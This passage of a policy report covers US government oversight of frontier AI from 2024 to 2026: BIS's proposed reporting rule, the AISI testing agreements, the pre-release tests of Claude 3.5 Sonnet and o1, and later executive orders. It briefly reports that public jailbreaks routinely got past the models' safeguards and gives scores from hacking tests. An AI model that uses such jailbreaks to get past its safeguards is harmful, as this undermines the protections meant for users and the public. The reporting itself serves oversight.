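- 15 January 2026: The fourth notice tells BIS about the second run, a month after it ended.

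If the developer then stopped all such activity, it would have to confirm this every quarter for seven quarters, until October 2027. A new training run or cluster would restart the count.

The events of that autumn show how a company could have complied fully and still left the government uninformed about a very large model. Several safety groups noticed this gap. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a Berkeley nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, proposed that companies promptly report any unplanned run above the threshold, for example within a week. It worried that developers might otherwise time risky runs to start just after a notice. Encode Justice wanted BIS to be able to ask questions around the time of a large training run and in the two weeks before a model's release.

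### What BIS would have asked

The notice itself could be a short email, and the substance would have come in the answers to BIS's questions. The questions had to cover at least four topics: the training plans, model weights and red-team results listed in the order, and other information on the models' safety and reliability or on activities and risks that raised national security concerns. Steptoe expected some companies to review their safety practices because their answers might affect later policy, even though BIS could not order them to do so.

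Two safety groups wanted the regulation to be more explicit. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, pointed out in its *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024) that BIS had named the order's four subjects for red-team tests, from biological weapons to self-replication, in the preamble but not in the text of the regulation. It also objected to a phrase, copied from the order, about measures "to improve performance" on red-team tests. A model that performs better on a test of whether it can help make a biological weapon is more dangerous. MIRI thought that questions about clusters could fit under the topics of training and model weights, but recommended adding a fifth topic, on clusters' location, capabilities, use and security, to make the subject explicit.

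BIS promised to treat the answers as confidential business information under the Act, but it planned to receive notices by ordinary email, which few of those who commented on it liked. METR recommended end-to-end encryption. SIIA suggested a dedicated portal, and warned that emailing an encrypted attachment and then its password would give both to anyone who broke into the inbox. SIIA, CCIA and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) also wanted an explicit exemption from public-records requests. The Act already restricts publication, so they were probably seeking reassurance more than a new protection.

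MIRI worried about nearly the opposite, that officials would cite secrecy as a reason to collect or share too little. It proposed three levels of confidentiality. Details of training methods would stay at the highest level, while results of dangerous-capability tests could be shared with the US AI Safety Institute, which had no legal power to demand them.

### How companies and advocates responded

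BIS accepted public comments for 30 days, until 11 October, under docket number BIS-2024-0047. The companies most likely to fall under the rule did not fundamentally object to it. According to Bullock, Anthropic asked for twice-yearly instead of quarterly reports, more time to respond, changes to some definitions and secure handling of the data. OpenAI asked BIS to collect only standardized information relevant to national security and to use it solely to ensure that safe and reliable AI remained available.

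OpenAI's proposed limit on how the government could use the reports would have mattered more than a change to the reporting schedule. Mayer Brown told clients that the reports would help the government decide whether to impose further licensing controls on AI. If BIS had accepted OpenAI's wording, the government arguably could not have used a company's answers to justify new restrictions on that company.

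The trade associations focused on the burden of reporting. The Chamber of Commerce wanted annual reports. SIIA and CCIA would have accepted reports every six months, and CCIA asked for 60 days to answer questions instead of 30. All three criticized BIS's estimate that the rule would take companies 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 333 hours each if 15 companies reported. The Chamber said a report would need staff from computing infrastructure, model development, testing, sales forecasting and legal teams.

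None of them offered a figure of its own. Even if BIS had underestimated the work tenfold, each company would have needed fewer than two full-time employees, a small expense compared with a training run that costs tens of millions of dollars. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements* (2024) also called the cost minimal compared with a developer's other expenses. SIIA's warning about start-ups is weak too, because few could afford to reach the threshold. The associations were more persuasive on the practical question of whether a company that had already reported a cluster had to report it again every quarter. BIS used "possess" in the preamble but "coming into possession" in the text, and the two wordings could lead to different answers.

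The safety groups supported the rule, and most wanted it to require more. Chaudhry asked for the raw data from red-team tests, because an average can hide a single case in which a model gave dangerous help. He also wanted anonymized profiles of the testers, including any financial ties to the developer, and a confidential channel through which employees could contact BIS. Palisade Research, another safety group, made a similar request for employees. MIRI wanted companies to describe how they would shut down a cluster in an emergency, and cited a fire at a French data center where cutting off the electricity took three hours.

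Chaudhry's most ambitious proposals were a national registry of large collections of AI chips and identity checks on American customers of cloud companies. In 2023, RAND had recommended checks on all customers, but Biden's order limited them to foreigners, and advocates were still asking for the broader version a year later.

The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank that generally favors light regulation of technology, agreed that the government should collect data on the industry but thought BIS had chosen the wrong trigger. It argued that some models that take a great deal of computation pose little danger, while some smaller ones may pose more. It preferred thresholds based on performance, in line with the AI Safety Institute's draft guidelines.

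MIRI and Encode Justice conceded part of this. MIRI estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match a 10²⁶-operation model two years later with about 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations and would not have to notify BIS. Both groups still thought computation was the best measure available and wanted BIS to review the threshold regularly. They were right about advance notice, because nobody can test a model's performance before it is trained. BIS could have used computation to require advance notice and test results to cover smaller models, but it proposed only the first.

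The Center for Data Innovation raised a separate objection on behalf of open-source projects, whose developers publish model weights for anyone to use. It argued that volunteers who build a model together may be unable to determine who owns or possesses it, and that reporting duties could discourage them from taking part. This concern was largely hypothetical in 2024, because a project needed a rich sponsor to reach 10²⁶ operations. However, questions about protecting weights would have made little sense for a company like Meta once it had published its weights.

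BIS never issued a final rule, so there is no official reply to any of these proposals and no way to tell which would have changed the text.

### Was the Defense Production Act stretched?

Republicans in Congress had been attacking the legal basis for months. In the opening statement at a House hearing, a member complained that Biden had used emergency powers to regulate AI without authorization from Congress, and asked, "What does this have to do with defense production?" The member also claimed that developers had to notify the government if they were even considering a new AI system, though the requirement applied only above the threshold.

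Representative Jay Obernolte of California put the objection to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo in June 2024. According to *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024), a hostile account by the libertarian Americans for Prosperity Foundation, she replied by citing other uses of the Act, including for semiconductors. If she meant BIS's surveys of the chip industry, the comparison was poor. In the defense authorization law for 2021, Congress had specifically instructed Commerce to use the Act for a survey of microelectronics, but it had given no such instruction for AI.

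The foundation repeated the argument in its comment on the rule, describing the Act as an emergency statute that officials should not use in ordinary times for purposes unrelated to defense production. Concern about the Act's information power predates its use for AI. Bullock quotes President George H. W. Bush, who said in 1992 that using the Act to collect industrial data in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately into the lives of Americans" who own and work in businesses.

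BIS answered in the preamble to the rule, where it tried to connect each kind of information with the defense industry. Manufacturers already use AI to make military equipment more accurate, improve signals intelligence and respond faster to cyberattacks, and more general models could extend these gains. The government therefore needed to know how many companies were developing such models, in case it had to stimulate production. It needed safety test results because an unreliable model in a weapon could kill people, and security information because an enemy might disable or manipulate a model the military relied on. It also needed to know about dangerous capabilities to prepare the defense industry for adversaries who might use them.

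The first of these reasons is conventional, since industrial surveys have always counted producers and their plans. The reasons for wanting safety and security information are also plausible, since any buyer of military equipment would want it. The last is the weakest, because testing whether a model can replicate itself reveals more about a threat than about industry's capacity to supply the armed forces. Rozman-Kendler's testimony in May might also have caused difficulty in court, because she had emphasized safety standards and public confidence and mentioned defense more briefly. A challenger could have argued that BIS developed its military reasoning afterward.

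Bullock thought that the critics had a reasonable political complaint but a weak legal case. Congress has widened the Act's definition of national defense to include homeland security, energy and critical infrastructure protection. Presidents of both parties have used the Act to send natural gas to California during the energy crisis of 2000–2001 and to stop Chinese companies from buying American semiconductor firms. These examples prove less than he suggests, because the presidents relied on other sections of the Act. They show that the Act reaches beyond weapons factories, but not whether its information section permits indefinite reporting.

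The wording of that section favors BIS on this point. Congress wrote that the power to obtain information "includes" the authority to perform industry studies, which implies that studies are one use among several. But the information must help to enforce or administer the Act, and the Supreme Court had decided in June 2024 that judges should interpret statutes themselves rather than defer to an agency's reading. BIS would probably have won on the basic duty to report, but its case would have been weaker if it had used its open-ended power to ask questions with no clear link to defense.

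No court had the chance to decide whether the rule was lawful. Bullock argued that only a company subject to the rule could realistically have sued, and the leading developers had already agreed to share similar information voluntarily. The Center for AI Policy supported the rule but urged Congress to authorize it explicitly, which would have settled the legal question and made the reporting requirement harder for a new president to abandon.

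### After the revocation

In October 2024, Bullock expected BIS to adopt an amended version of the rule soon unless the next administration changed course. Republicans had promised in their platform that July to repeal the AI order. Trump did so on 20 January 2025, in an order that rescinded dozens of Biden's directives. Three days later, in Executive Order 14179, he told officials to review everything agencies had done under the AI order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with his policy of removing barriers to American leadership in AI.

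BIS had taken more than ten months to publish its proposal, which left 131 days before the inauguration to analyze the comments and finish the rule. This was very little time for a federal rulemaking. Because there was no final rule to repeal, the new officials could stop work on the proposal.

The bureau never finalized the rule, so the proposal has no legal effect, though the bureau does not appear to have published a formal withdrawal. To revive the proposal, a later administration would need a new justification to replace the revoked order and, after such a long gap, almost certainly a new round of comments.

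The government might not need a rule to collect information from AI developers. Trump's revocation of Biden's AI order left in place Executive Order 13603, the 2012 directive that delegates the president's information-gathering power under the Defense Production Act to Commerce. While that power remains in force, BIS could send developers another compulsory survey like that of January 2024 without first asking for comments. But companies have no standing duty to report when their plans change. The Trump administration has preferred voluntary arrangements for the most capable models, and no federal rule has replaced the one that BIS proposed.

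California now collects some of the same information. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations but, unlike BIS's proposal, counts later fine-tuning toward it. Developers above the threshold must report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The law does not require reports on computing clusters, and a developer can begin a training run of any size without telling the state or the federal government in advance.

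## The testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic

Under agreements of 29 August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute could test new models from OpenAI and Anthropic itself, as long as each company kept cooperating. Two weeks later BIS, also part of the Commerce Department, proposed a rule that would not have provided this access. BIS planned instead to collect the results of tests that developers ran on their own models.

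### What the agreements provided

The institute signed a separate memorandum of understanding with each company. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the memorandums had these main elements:

- The institute would receive access to each company's major new models before and after their public release.
- Its staff and the company's would do joint research on how to evaluate a model's capabilities and risks, and on how to reduce the risks.
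- The institute planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies, working closely with the UK AISI.

Access after release matters because testers can take longer over a model that is already on sale, and because developers often update their models.

NIST did not publish the memorandums. A spokesperson cited "commercial sensitivities", according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing*. This is a good reason to withhold the release dates of unannounced products but a weaker one for withholding general terms, which NIST could have published with the sensitive details removed. Outsiders do not know what counted as a "major" model, how many days the testers had, or whether the institute needed a company's permission to publish its findings. They also do not know whether testers could use a version of the model without its safety training. That access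 would have made a large difference, because testers learn little about whether a model can fulfill a dangerous request if it refuses.

NIST's description of the agreements mentioned no power for the institute to delay a release. If its staff had found a serious danger, they could have told the company and other officials, but the company would still have decided what to do. The agreements provided the independent review that Jeff Alstott of RAND had recommended, but not the veto.

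### Why the companies agreed

Both companies had already promised most of this in the voluntary commitments of July 2023, which said that outsiders as well as the companies' own staff would test new models but did not specify who the outsiders would be. NIST said that evaluations under the agreements would build on those commitments. The companies may also have been answering questions about their own tests in the compulsory survey that BIS had sent in January. If so, letting officials see more was a smaller step.

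Anthropic had already taken part in government testing before its August agreement with the US institute. In June 2024 it gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the UK AISI before release, and the UK AISI shared its results with the US institute under a partnership the two governments had signed in April, according to MeriTalk, a publication on government technology. The August agreement allowed the US institute to test Anthropic's models itself. Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, told MeriTalk that the institute's expertise would help the company test its models rigorously before releasing them widely. This is the company's public account of its motives, but it is consistent with the testing in June.

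OpenAI was under more visible pressure than Anthropic. On 22 July, five senators led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii asked its chief executive, Sam Altman, whether the company would let government agencies test its next foundation model before release. On 1 August, Altman announced that OpenAI was already working with the US AI Safety Institute on an agreement for early access. The talks had probably started before the senators wrote, since ten days is little time to negotiate such an agreement, but their letter gave him a reason to announce them.

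California's SB 1047 is the most commonly suggested hidden motive for the agreements. State Senator Scott Wiener's bill covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. It would have required their developers to write safety plans, be able to shut a model down and hire outside auditors, and it would have let the state's attorney general sue them. The legislature gave final approval to the bill on the day NIST announced the agreements. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) mentioned the two events together.

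OpenAI had told Wiener on 21 August that it opposed the bill, arguing that the federal government should set the rules for the most advanced models. Eight days later Altman welcomed the agreement and wrote that "we think it's important that this happens at a national level". He may have meant that federal testing made a state law unnecessary, but he may also have been thinking of competition with other countries, since his next sentence was about the US continuing to lead. The idea that OpenAI signed the agreement to weaken the bill is an inference.

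The same inference is weak for Anthropic, which wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom on 21 August that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. A company trying to avoid the bill would be unlikely to write that. Anthropic signed the same kind of agreement at the same time, so SB 1047 cannot be necessary to explain the agreements, though it may have made OpenAI more eager to sign. Newsom vetoed the bill a month later.

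There is little direct evidence that outside advocates took part in the agreements. Neither NIST's announcement nor the companies' statements credit a think tank or a funder, though such announcements rarely do. Advocates more plausibly had an indirect influence. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, when no government had a testing institute. This helped show that an outside body could test a model without delaying its release for long. Advocacy groups including Encode Justice also sponsored SB 1047. If that bill pushed OpenAI toward federal testing, they deserve some of the credit for its agreement, although they had not asked for it.

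The companies' consent explains the agreements more than outside advocacy does. OpenAI and Anthropic could both have refused, and each had reasons to accept that did not depend on any adviser: an existing promise, free help from government experts, and a way to show customers that someone else had examined its models.

### The test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Anthropic released an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024, less than two months after signing. The American and British institutes had tested it beforehand and published their results on 19 November. They ran separate tests in four areas: biology, hacking, software development and the model's safeguards. They compared it with the June version and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview, though not in every test.

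In the technical report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) described most of the tests as agent tasks. The model received a goal and software tools, proposed an action, saw the result and proposed another, until it succeeded or ran out of steps. Before running the full tests, staff tried the model on practice tasks and corrected prompts and tools that were holding it back.

In biology, the US institute tested the model on 1,166 multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, a public benchmark of practical research tasks such as interpreting DNA sequences and correcting laboratory procedures. The model did much worse than human experts at planning gene cloning, troubleshooting procedures and reading scientific figures, but matched them at reading tables. With access to a programming tool, it did slightly better than the experts on DNA and protein sequences. The UK AISI did not publish its biology results.

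The hacking tests consisted of "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a system or decodes a file to find a hidden string. The UK AISI used 47 challenges, 32 written privately by experts and 15 taken from a public competition. The model had ten attempts at each and needed to succeed only once. This rule is sensible because a real hacker can usually tell whether an attack has worked and try again.

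The upgraded model solved 90 percent of the 29 challenges that British reviewers had judged suitable for technically skilled people without security training, compared with 82 percent for the June version and 52 percent for GPT-4o. On the 14 challenges suited to an apprentice with one to three years' experience, the upgraded model solved 36 percent, the June version 29 percent and GPT-4o none. The upgraded model therefore solved just one more of these harder challenges than the June version, five compared with four.

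British specialists also helped the model with a few challenges to see how much assistance it needed. On one, it could not produce a working attack even after they told it the correct strategy and gave it partly written code. On another, it made a correct plan for intercepting network traffic but could not carry it out.

The US institute used Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges from professional-level competitions. The upgraded model solved 13 of them in at least one of ten attempts, against 14 for the best comparison model. No model solved any of the 16 challenges that had taken the fastest human team more than 75 minutes.

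The US institute tested the model's software development ability on nine machine-learning problems, such as improving a program that identifies marine wildlife in undersea photographs. The model averaged 57 percent on a scale where 0 percent meant no improvement and 100 percent matched the best human result. The best comparison model averaged 48 percent, but the difference was not statistically significant. On the UK AISI's own tasks, the upgraded model was about level with the best comparison model in software engineering and 12 points ahead in general reasoning.

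Both institutes tested the model's built-in safeguards with jailbreaks, which are inputs written to make a model answer requests it should refuse. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, publicly known jailbreaks defeated the safeguards in most of the American institute's cases, and the British testers also routinely got past them. Researchers had found the same weakness in other companies' models.

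The Center for AI Policy, the advocacy group that had supported BIS's reporting rule, called the biology and safeguard results alarming. It was right about the safeguards, but the biology results justify less concern because the model beat experts on only one of five question sets, and the questions covered ordinary laboratory work rather than weapons.

### The test of o1

OpenAI had given both institutes early access to a research version of o1-preview, which it released two weeks after signing its agreement, but they published no separate report on it. Their first published test of an OpenAI model was of its successor, o1, a "reasoning" model that worked through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024, and the institutes published their results on 18 December.

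The tests covered the same areas as before except safeguards, and compared o1 with o1-preview, GPT-4o and both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped with the American hacking tests, and experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology. Agencies responsible for national security were using the agreements within four months, which suggests that the government wanted this access for its own reasons.

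The model's best result was on Cybench, where it solved 18 of the 40 challenges. These included every challenge that any comparison model had solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them had solved. Its biology results were similar to those of the best comparison models. The programming tool again helped, mainly with DNA and protein sequences. The table gives the main scores from both tests, with the best comparison model's score in brackets.

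| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| UK: apprentice-level hacking challenges | 36% (29%) | 36% (46%) |
| US: machine-learning problems, average improvement | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| UK: software engineering | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |

The low score for software engineering probably understates what o1 could do. The version the institutes received had trouble using tools and formatting its answers. Staff rewrote prompts and added ways for the model to recover from errors, but warned that a version better suited to tools might score higher.

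The two tests also show how much a score depends on the method. The upgraded Claude averaged 57 percent on the machine-learning problems in November. In December it was one of the models compared with o1, and the best of those averaged 49 percent. Unless the US institute left Claude out of that test, its score fell by at least eight points in a month, presumably because staff had changed the tasks, tools or scoring. Most of the differences between models in the table are about that large.

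### What a short test can show

A model that breaks into a test system has shown that it can, however brief the test, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it can't. Testers had limited time with each model and tried only a few ways of prompting it, while users would have months to find better ones. The institutes also spent far less on each task than paying a human to do it would have cost. Allowing more steps might not have helped much, since halving the number allowed on Cybench lowered the upgraded Claude's success rate by less than one percentage point. Better tools or prompts might have made more difference.

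Short tests also favor subjects that staff can score automatically. Multiple-choice questions are quick to mark, but they cannot show whether a novice could carry out a dangerous experiment with a model's help. To test this, the US institute recommended "human uplift" studies, in which people attempt laboratory tasks with AI assistance. Neither evaluation covered self-replication, one of the four subjects on which Biden's order had required companies to report test results.

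The institutes acknowledged these limits, writing in the Claude report that readers should not take the results as an indication of whether the model was safe or appropriate for release. So neither evaluation amounted to government approval, although a company could benefit from giving customers the impression that it did.

No public evidence shows that either test changed a release. Both companies received the findings before releasing their models. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) mentions that the institutes tested the model but omits their results. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* records the joint test and a separate assessment by METR. The institutes published their findings four weeks after Claude's release and 13 days after o1's.

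The results gave the companies little reason to delay release. Delaying a model that is about as capable as others already on sale prevents little harm, even when its safeguards are weak. It remained untested whether the institute's findings could have stopped the release of a much more dangerous model.

Later work under the agreements did change products. In September 2025 OpenAI said that the US testers had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that operates a computer. Together the flaws could have let an attacker take control of a user's session, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Anthropic said that month that it had redesigned part of its safeguards because of a jailbreak found by government testers. Both companies made these changes voluntarily and in their own interest.

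By 2026, the 2024 scores were mainly of historical interest. The models in the institutes' first tests could not solve a challenge that took skilled people an hour and a half. In spring 2026, Anthropic limited access to a new model, Mythos, because it feared that hackers would use it against critical infrastructure.

### From AISI to CAISI

The Trump administration kept the agreements but changed the body that ran them. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", according to MeriTalk, and promised that the center would keep commercial AI systems secure.

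The new mandate changed the work less than the new name suggested. A summary by SSTI, a nonprofit that follows science and technology policy, lists voluntary agreements with developers among the center's duties. The center was to be industry's main contact in the government for testing, a role that Biden's National Security Memorandum had already given the institute. Its evaluations would concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons, all of which the institute had tested for or planned to test for under Biden. The new duties were more nationalist. The center was to judge foreign AI systems for security flaws and hidden influence, and to oppose foreign regulation that the administration considered burdensome for American companies.

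The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the outcome. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie attributed the survival of the institute's core mission to support from lawmakers of both parties, industry groups and the public. The group favors AI safeguards and had reason to present the result as a success. But industry support is a credible part of the explanation, because voluntary testing placed little burden on the companies and most of them preferred it to regulation.

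### The agreements and the postponed order of May 2026

In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Like the earlier memorandums, they covered testing before and after release, and related research. A spokesperson told Axios (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*) that the department had renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The new terms reflected Lutnick's instructions and Trump's AI action plan. The department did not explain what had changed, so the public cannot compare the 2024 and 2026 versions.

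The White House was already considering a stronger role because Mythos's hacking abilities had alarmed officials. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) described a draft order under which companies could voluntarily submit their most advanced models to national security agencies up to 90 days before release. Officials had spent weeks negotiating it, and OpenAI and Anthropic had indicated their support. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May, but that day he postponed it indefinitely, with executives already traveling to Washington for the ceremony. He said he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

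David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, lobbied him against the order at the last moment, as did Elon Musk, who owns xAI, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Sacks had reportedly said earlier in the week that he would not oppose the order. He then told Trump that voluntary vetting would become a licensing system in practice and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory. The order would have covered models from both Musk's and Zuckerberg's companies.

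This is better evidence of outside influence than anything known about the agreements of 2024. The callers spoke to the president before he decided, and he gave a reason close to theirs. The result would very probably have been different without them, since the White House had already invited the guests. The order's supporters had less success that week. More than 60 of Trump's allies, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, had signed an open letter asking for stronger measures that would have the government test and approve powerful models before release.

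The victory lasted 12 days, until Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, called the order nearly identical to the postponed draft. In the published text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), Trump still claimed credit for removing Biden's constraints on developers.

BGR (2026), a lobbying firm, found two notable differences between the versions. The government would have a model for up to 30 days, instead of up to 90, before the developer shared it with other trusted partners. Some industry officials had wanted 14. Trump also added the commerce secretary to the officials whom others had to consult under the order. According to Kahn, Commerce and the intelligence agencies had been competing for control of testing, and Commerce's experts did not necessarily have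 access to the classified information they might need. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) thought assessments under the order might build on those CAISI already ran.

The order gave agencies 60 days to work out the details, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). They finished on time. In August, Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026) reported that the framework covered cybersecurity and that companies could decline to take part. The White House had still not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. NIST had also withheld the company agreements in 2024.

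### Testing moves toward the White House

Meanwhile, the government had begun to restrict access to a model, a power that the 2024 memorandums did not give it on paper. The press reported in May that the White House had stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos. Kahn described this as an ad hoc licensing process for a single model. Officials were less strict with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, although tests by OpenAI and the British institute suggested that it was almost as capable. A company's formal right to release a model had come to matter less than whether officials objected, and they did not object consistently.

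Officials also changed the relationship with Britain that had been part of the original arrangement. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK AISI, by then called the AI Security Institute, until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, relayed reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official said the request was made partly "because they're American companies". Anthropic did not give the British institute its Mythos 5.1 model. The order had been the reverse in June 2024, when the Americans learned about a new Claude model from British testers.

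The center was losing independence. By October the administration had renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence". Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a story by The Information that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House and report to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the center.

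AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published in November, reported that the center had lost two directors since April and that the head of NIST was filling in. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It had stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress had been asking why since August. Critics told AP that political officials might alter or suppress findings. Others thought that closeness to the president could bring the center more money and attention. Both could happen, since a White House that cares more about a testing body also has more reason to control what it publishes.

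The center still published some work. On 24 November it asked for public comment on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people do things they otherwise could not. The center's predecessor had recommended studies of this kind in the Claude report two years earlier. The center's page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, also listed an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026. Neither publication gives the public information about the safety of a new American model, which was the purpose of the reports on Claude and o1.

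Private evaluators have taken over some of that work. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four of them, including METR, and linked them to the voluntary AI safety accord it had signed at the White House in September. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the evaluators will have access to unfinished versions of models, source code and training data, depending on what each assessment needs. OpenAI expects them to publish reports. The government has been less open about its own testing, but OpenAI chose its evaluators and, like the other developers, can limit their access or end the arrangement.

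## The National Security Memorandum of October 2024

When the US AI Safety Institute signed its testing agreements in August 2024, no law or presidential directive mentioned it. Biden gave it an official role on 24 October, when he signed the National Security Memorandum on AI (NSM-25). The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* that a senior official called the memorandum "a formal charter" for the institute. But most of the memorandum was about getting military and intelligence agencies to use AI and keeping the United States ahead of its rivals.

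### Adoption and competition

*National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024) set three objectives for the United States, which were to lead the world in developing safe AI, to use powerful AI for national security with suitable safeguards, and to work with other countries on governing it. *The National Security Memo on AI* (Shaw, 2025), written for the Institute for Law & AI, counted more than 80 mandatory tasks for agencies. The memorandum's classified annex covered further subjects, including how to counter adversaries' use of AI.

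Section 3.3, about a quarter of the published text, dealt with the dangers of advanced models. Elsewhere, Biden told three departments to use all their legal powers to bring foreign AI specialists into the country. Intelligence agencies had to identify how foreign governments might disrupt the AI supply chain, and the committee that screens foreign investment had to consider whether a deal would expose secret training methods. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies had 30 days to set up a working group on buying AI more quickly.

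Biden also wanted data centers and power lines built faster, but he could do little by himself. His national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the country might need tens or even hundreds of gigawatts of new clean power, when its total generating capacity was about 1,250 gigawatts. The memorandum only told the White House chief of staff's office to coordinate permits and incentives because, as CSIS pointed out, Congress and the states control much of the money and many of the rules.

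The published text never names China, but one official told reporters that failing to adopt AI could expose the country to "a strategic surprise by our rivals, such as China" (Miller and Lennett, 2024, *White House AI Memo Promises to Balance National Security Interests with Privacy*). Officials also told CSIS they had taken inspiration from early Cold War strategy papers on nuclear and space technology.

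Sullivan presented the safety provisions as part of the same competition. He argued that agencies are slower to use tools they do not trust, so testing would "enable us to move faster, not slow us down". CSIS added that clear limits can encourage use, because officials often avoid new tools for fear of breaking rules they don't know about. Someone who cared only about military advantage could have accepted this argument, which makes it harder to credit the safety provisions to safety advocates.

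### What section 3.3 required

Section 3.3(c) made the institute the government's main point of contact with private AI developers for voluntary testing before and after a model's release. It also required the Commerce Department to build a lasting capacity to lead unclassified safety tests for the government. These tests were to cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons, "system autonomy" and other risks as appropriate, and could also address privacy, discrimination and free expression. The section assigned nuclear risks to the Energy Department.

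The institute's job was to find out what malicious users could do with a commercial model. It had no authority over which models the military and intelligence agencies could use. Under section 3.3(d), each agency judged the systems it wanted to buy.

Section 3.3(e) gave it 180 days to pursue tests of at least two frontier models before their release, "subject to private sector cooperation". The institute could therefore have met the requirement by asking for access and being refused. The companies had no duty at all. Staff had to test whether a model could:

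- help with offensive hacking;
- speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons;
- carry out malicious behavior autonomously;
- automate the development and deployment of other models with these abilities.

The memorandum also defined a frontier model more loosely than BIS had in its proposed reporting rule. The definition covered general-purpose systems near the cutting edge on public benchmarks or similar assessments, with no minimum amount of training computation. This suited the AI Safety Institute, which would test finished models.

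The institute had to share its findings, and any suggested fixes, with the developer, the national security adviser and other agencies. If any agency found that a dual-use foundation model could significantly harm public safety, the institute would tell the developer and pass on recommendations, which the developer could ignore. The institute also had to publish guidance for developers, develop or recommend benchmarks for general abilities such as science and coding, and report to the president every year.

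Some dangers require classified tests. An evaluator cannot judge whether a model's advice about a nuclear weapon is correct without knowing the correct answer, which is usually secret. Section 3.3(f) assigned classified hacking tests to the National Security Agency (NSA), which would measure how much a misused model could speed up an attack. It assigned tests for nuclear and radiological risks to the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains the nuclear arsenal.

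The nuclear program was the most detailed. The Energy Department had to try to build facilities for classified and unclassified tests, regularly updated automated evaluations, and secure ways to transfer companies' models into the facilities. It had 30 days after receiving a model to finish a first evaluation. Testers would try the model as supplied and, where appropriate, after extra training that might make it more capable. Anyone who steals a model, or downloads one whose weights are public, can also give it extra training.

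Every agency that tested AI had to give the institute its results within 30 days, subject to secrecy rules. This would have let one office compare, for the first time, what the government's hacking, nuclear and biological specialists had found in the same model.

Section 3.3(g), on chemical and biological weapons, was less advanced. It called for a roadmap for classified evaluations, including safeguards so that nobody would mistake the tests for weapons development, a reasonable worry since the United States has signed treaties banning both kinds of weapon. Agencies also had to support better screening of DNA orders, on which Jeff Alstott of RAND had given Congress detailed proposals in 2023.

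The rest of the section was mostly about research. One unusual clause told defense and intelligence agencies to consider whether AI could work out secrets from redacted documents they had already released.

### Deadlines and results

Biden's term ended 88 days after he signed the memorandum, and every dated task in section 3.3 fell due after that.

| Deadline | Duty | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
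| 21 February 2025 (120 days) | NSA: develop rapid classified hacking tests | NSA staff helped test OpenAI's o1 in 2024; classified work unknown |
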